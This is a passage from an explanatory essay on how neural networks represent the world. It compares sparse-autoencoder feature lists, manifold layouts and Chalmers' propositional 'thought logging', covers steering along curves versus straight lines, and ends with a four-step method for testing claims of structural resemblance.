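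Later tests gave the idea mixed support. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of one text model into those of another without matched examples. But both models were trained on text, so the statistics of language could explain the result. Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, networks for images and text still tended to place the same items near each other, but most of the apparent convergence in their overall geometry disappeared.

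Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that whether a network's internal states refer to the world depends more on how it was trained than on the type of input it receives. In their view, a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if training selected the state because it carries that information. A model trained on text can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text, and training for factual accuracy can meet the second. They suggest more tentatively that training on prediction alone may also meet the second condition in a domain with strict rules, such as a board game, where tracking the board helps to predict the next move. Training on images is not enough to ensure reference to the world, because it might select only for patterns of pixels.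 Giving the model a robot body is not enough either if a separate system controls the body.

Coelho Mollo and Millière see a more important difference in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models learn from a combination of images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. In their view, some of the models' internal states persist because they help the robot bring about a particular result in the world.

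How far a network's internal states resemble the world, rather than only its training data, depends on the kind of training. If a robot model only learns to reproduce recorded movements of reaching for a cup, its error is the difference between its movement and the recorded one, much as a language model's error depends on the next word in a text. Copying a recorded movement that missed the cup would therefore give zero error. If training also depends on whether the robot picks up the cup, an internal state that misplaces the cup will usually lead to failure, even if that state matches the camera image perfectly.

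## What difference does the answer make to interpreting a network?

People who study trained networks usually want to find out what a model relies on, or to change one of its answers. To do either, they need a description of its internal states, and there are two main kinds. One treats the states rather like symbols, listing labelled features such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "sadness" with a number for how active each is. The other treats them like positions on a map, such as a ring of months with the current input marked at one point.

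### Features as directions

Most feature lists rest on the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has its own direction in activation space and an activation pattern is the sum of the vectors for the features present. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, if the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the pattern for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). As mentioned earlier, a plain sum like this loses word order.

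*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith takes the strong form to imply that any mechanism in a network can be usefully broken down into such directions. A mechanism that could not be usefully broken down this way would then be evidence against the strong form.

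A layer with 2,048 units has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network fits in more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a feature of strength 1 adds an error of about 0.02 when a later layer reads a different feature. If 100 other features are active, the errors partly cancel and typically come to about 0.2. With 2,000 active, they come to about 1, which is as large as the signal, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

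A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover the list of features from one layer's activations, **x**. It works in two steps:

**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = *W*_d **f** + **b**_d

The encoder turns **x** into a much longer list of feature strengths, **f**, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get **x̂**, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

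|**x** − **x̂**|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, scaled by *λ*, penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The features have no labels during training. Afterwards, people or another language model propose a label for each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) describes the best-known example, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time and just under half seemed interpretable. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own features. One feature responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

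### A label and an amount

A feature direction combines the two formats, because the choice of direction acts as a label and the distance a pattern extends along it acts as a magnitude. Directions nearly at right angles to one another are about equally far apart, like the one-hot vectors for ten cities, so swapping the directions for "Rwanda" and "sadness" would do no harm if someone also adjusted the later weights. But if greater distance along a direction stands for more heat, scrambling the distances would cause errors that a weighted sum could not repair. Lee and colleagues defined purity using the ten city letters printed in several sizes, which also combine a label with an amount.

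It isn't always clear what the amount stands for. It could be the degree of the property itself, such as how hot something is, or it could be the model's confidence that the concept is present, which McCoy and colleagues mention as a possibility. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment doesn't distinguish between these. It also doesn't show that the later layers respond to small differences in the amount, because a feature that is either on or off could have produced the same result.

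### Twelve correct features and no calendar

Now take the earlier circle of twelve months, 30° apart, and give it a radius of 1. An autoencoder could give each month a feature whose direction points at that month. If *θ* is the angle between the input and the feature's direction, the feature's strength could be

7.46 cos *θ* − 6.46, or zero if this is negative

The feature's strength is 1 for its own month and zero for every other month, including the neighbouring ones, where cos 30° is 0.87. The reconstruction is perfect, and every label is correct.

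None of the twelve features contains the order of the months. The list of feature strengths for January is equally far from the lists for February and July, and sorting the features alphabetically would lose no information. The order is only in the angles between the decoder's directions, so a researcher has to compare the features to find it.

A smaller autoencoder could reconstruct the same circle with four features, pointing at January, April, July and October:

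| Month | With twelve features | With four features (January, April, July, October directions) |
|---|---|---|
| January | "January" at 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| February | "February" at 1 | 0.87, 0.50, 0, 0 |
| March | "March" at 1 | 0.50, 0.87, 0, 0 |
| April | "April" at 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| July | "July" at 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

These four numbers work as coordinates, and neighbouring months have similar ones. The individual features are harder to name, though. The first is active from November to March, so someone would probably label it "winter". The version with the cleaner labels doesn't show which months are next to each other.

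The penalty on total strength is lower with twelve features than with four. February's feature strengths add up to 1 with twelve features but 0.87 + 0.50 = 1.37 with four. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this effect when they trained autoencoders on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and then 24 features, each feature covered a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. An autoencoder's output can therefore look like a set of symbols or a set of coordinates depending on its size and its penalty, so that output is poor evidence about the network's own format.

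The number of features an autoencoder finds may be a poor guide to how many concepts a network has. Michaud and colleagues simulated an autoencoder with 100 million features, on data in which the most common item lay on a manifold and every other item was either present or absent. When covering the manifold more finely kept reducing the error, the autoencoder found only 3 million of the items, because most of its features covered the manifold. They leave open whether this happens in practice. When they trained autoencoders on points that varied in distance from the centre as well as direction, extra features soon stopped helping.

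### What autoencoders do with real curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold with a few shared coordinates, which they call "capture", or with many local features, which they call "tiling". For each of several known manifolds, they added features one at a time and measured how much of the manifold they could reconstruct. The autoencoders usually needed many more features than the manifold had dimensions. They call this mixture of capture and tiling "dilution", because the features overlap and partly duplicate one another.

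When the inputs were years, most of the autoencoders had some features that activated for a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. A smooth circle divided into arcs would give the same result, as with Levy and Geva's digit probes, so these features don't show that Llama stores years as written digits.

Automatic labels can also mislead. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up to Anthropic's work on line breaks, reports that such labels often miss a feature's role in counting characters.

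A researcher can try to reassemble the layout by working out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues found the circles of days and months by grouping features with similar decoder directions. In Llama, however, Bhalla and colleagues found that comparing decoder directions did not separate the features for colours, days and temperatures. Looking at which features are active together worked better. "Wednesday" and "Thursday" features exclude each other, whereas features for unrelated topics are independent. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, to estimate which features attract or exclude each other. The method separated the three groups and found a previously unknown manifold for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

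Exclusion alone wouldn't recover the calendar order in the example above, because each of the twelve features excludes all the others equally. Real features overlap more, which leaves some trace of the order. Even so, Bhalla and colleagues consider the approach a workaround until there are tools that look for manifolds directly.

### The right order but different distances

Describing a layout directly requires defining what it means for the layout to match the domain. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. A feature that is only ever present or absent has a single value, so a list of such features is a special case of a layout.

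Modell and colleagues distinguish a weaker and a stronger match between patterns and the values they represent. In the weaker match, patterns and values correspond one to one and continuously, so a sequence of years becomes a curve with the years in order. In the stronger match, the length of the curve between two patterns is also proportional to the distance between their values. They prove that the stronger match follows if the cosine between nearby patterns depends only on the distance between their values and falls as that distance grows.

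They tested both on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The order was almost perfect, with a rank correlation (Kendall's *τ*) of 0.97. The lengths had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out. Recent years were more spread out, so the lengths did not match the number of years between dates. On the log scale, 1900 to 1910 has a length of log 119 − log 109 = 0.09, and 1989 to 1999 has a length of log 30 − log 20 = 0.41.

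A list with one feature for each year would not show this stretching. However, Modell and colleagues chose the new scale after seeing that the old one failed. A fairer test would be to predict the stretching in another model from that model's release date.

### Steering along a curve

The choice between a list and a layout matters when someone edits a network. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. The standard method adds the difference between two average patterns, which moves the activations in a straight line. In the invented calendar, the midpoint of the line from January to April is only 0.71 from the centre of the circle, and none of the twelve features is active there. Moving around the circle instead passes through February and March.

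*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared steering a small Llama model along a straight line with steering it along a curve. The model was given lists of random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, its predictions had roughly the right mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread). The model's internal patterns for different means, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay along a curve. The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. Steering along the straight line made the predictions much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread closer to 100. A researcher with only the labels "mean 300" and "mean 700" would have had no reason to expect the extra spread on the straight line.

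In their experiments with days and ages, described earlier, Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the steered outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention. Steering along straight lines made outputs stray 2.8 times as far, on average, as steering along curves. They then worked backwards, choosing a smooth sequence of outputs and having a computer search for activations that would produce it. The resulting path fitted the curve through the activations better than a straight line did, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

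They found a similar difference in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. When they moved the network's internal state in a straight line between two positions, the predicted car blurred and then jumped to its destination. When they moved the state along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

Steering along a curve takes more preparation. According to *Curveball Steering* (2026), such a method has to convert activations into a few coordinates with little loss, do its arithmetic there, and then approximately convert the result back. Wurgaft and colleagues could set up their coordinates because they already knew how days and ages are ordered. There is no agreed ordering for flattery or refusal, two behaviours they suggest as future tests.

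Sarfati and colleagues steered the last layer, and Wurgaft and colleagues also edited their language model close to the output, so a curve is the better route for edits this late in the network. In an early layer, Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states for the days of the week, and a list of seven labels might describe that layer more accurately.

### Logging what a system believes and wants

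Lists and layouts both leave out propositions and a system's attitudes toward them, which Chalmers considers essential. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is still not enough, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. Chalmers therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence.

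The long-term aim is "thought logging", a program that would keep a running record of these attitudes. For a chess system, the record might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

Existing methods do only part of this. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Chalmers describes, trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to work out which name goes with which country. They could then read from a model's activations that Greg lives in Italy. But the method works only for kinds of proposition that researchers have prepared for. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody expected, but they can't have a feature for every proposition. With 1,000 names and 200 countries, "lives in" alone would need 200,000 features. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probes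 from beliefs to goals.

Chalmers doesn't assume that a network must think in sentences for a log of sentences to describe it accurately. He also counts map-like states as "generalized propositional attitudes", because a mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be true or false even though it isn't structured like a sentence.

Writing such a map out as sentences, however, can hide its structure. If Llama-2 has a map of the almost 40,000 places that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, the map fixes about 800 million distances between pairs of places. A log could list every distance without showing that they all follow from about 40,000 pairs of coordinates. Someone who wants to know how a model compares distances would therefore learn more from the map's layout. The table matches some common tasks with the description that suits each one.

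| Task | Suitable description | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which topics a model is processing | List of features | The order of graded values, and who did what to whom |
| Shift a date, a count or an estimate by a chosen amount | Layout | Which person or thing the value belongs to |
| Find out what a model takes to be true or is aiming at | Propositions with attitudes | Graded relations too numerous to list |

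The last two can work together. To change a model's belief about when a bridge opened, for example, one would need to know which date is bound to the bridge and how dates are laid out.

### How to test a claim of structural resemblance

Suppose someone claims that a layer of a language model contains a map of the year. Four steps would test the claim:

1. **Name the relation.** "The layer represents the months" is too vague to fail. "The angle between two months' patterns is proportional to the number of months between them" specifies the vehicles, the relation among them and the relation in the target domain.

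2. **Predict it on held-out items.** Fit the circle to eight months, then predict where the other four lie. Leaving out four months in a row is a harder test than leaving out every third month. Repeat the procedure with the months shuffled, and on the network before training, to see how good a fit chance would give. Sarfati and colleagues did something similar when they constructed a probe for a mean of 350 by interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400, without training it.

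3. **Intervene on the relation.** Replacing January's pattern with April's only tests whether the model uses single states. Instead, rearrange all twelve patterns, retrain the weights that read them, and see whether the model still makes more mistakes than before. Choose a layer well before the one where the answer appears.

4. **Compare rival targets.** Other structures may fit the same patterns. If the layer mirrored hours of daylight, March and September would lie close together, but on a calendar they are on opposite sides. For Modell and colleagues, the rivals were two scales of time that put the years in the same order, so only the distances could separate them. The statistics of the training text should always be among the rivals. An experiment like the one Williams proposes for capital cities could show whether the model depends on them or on the calendar.
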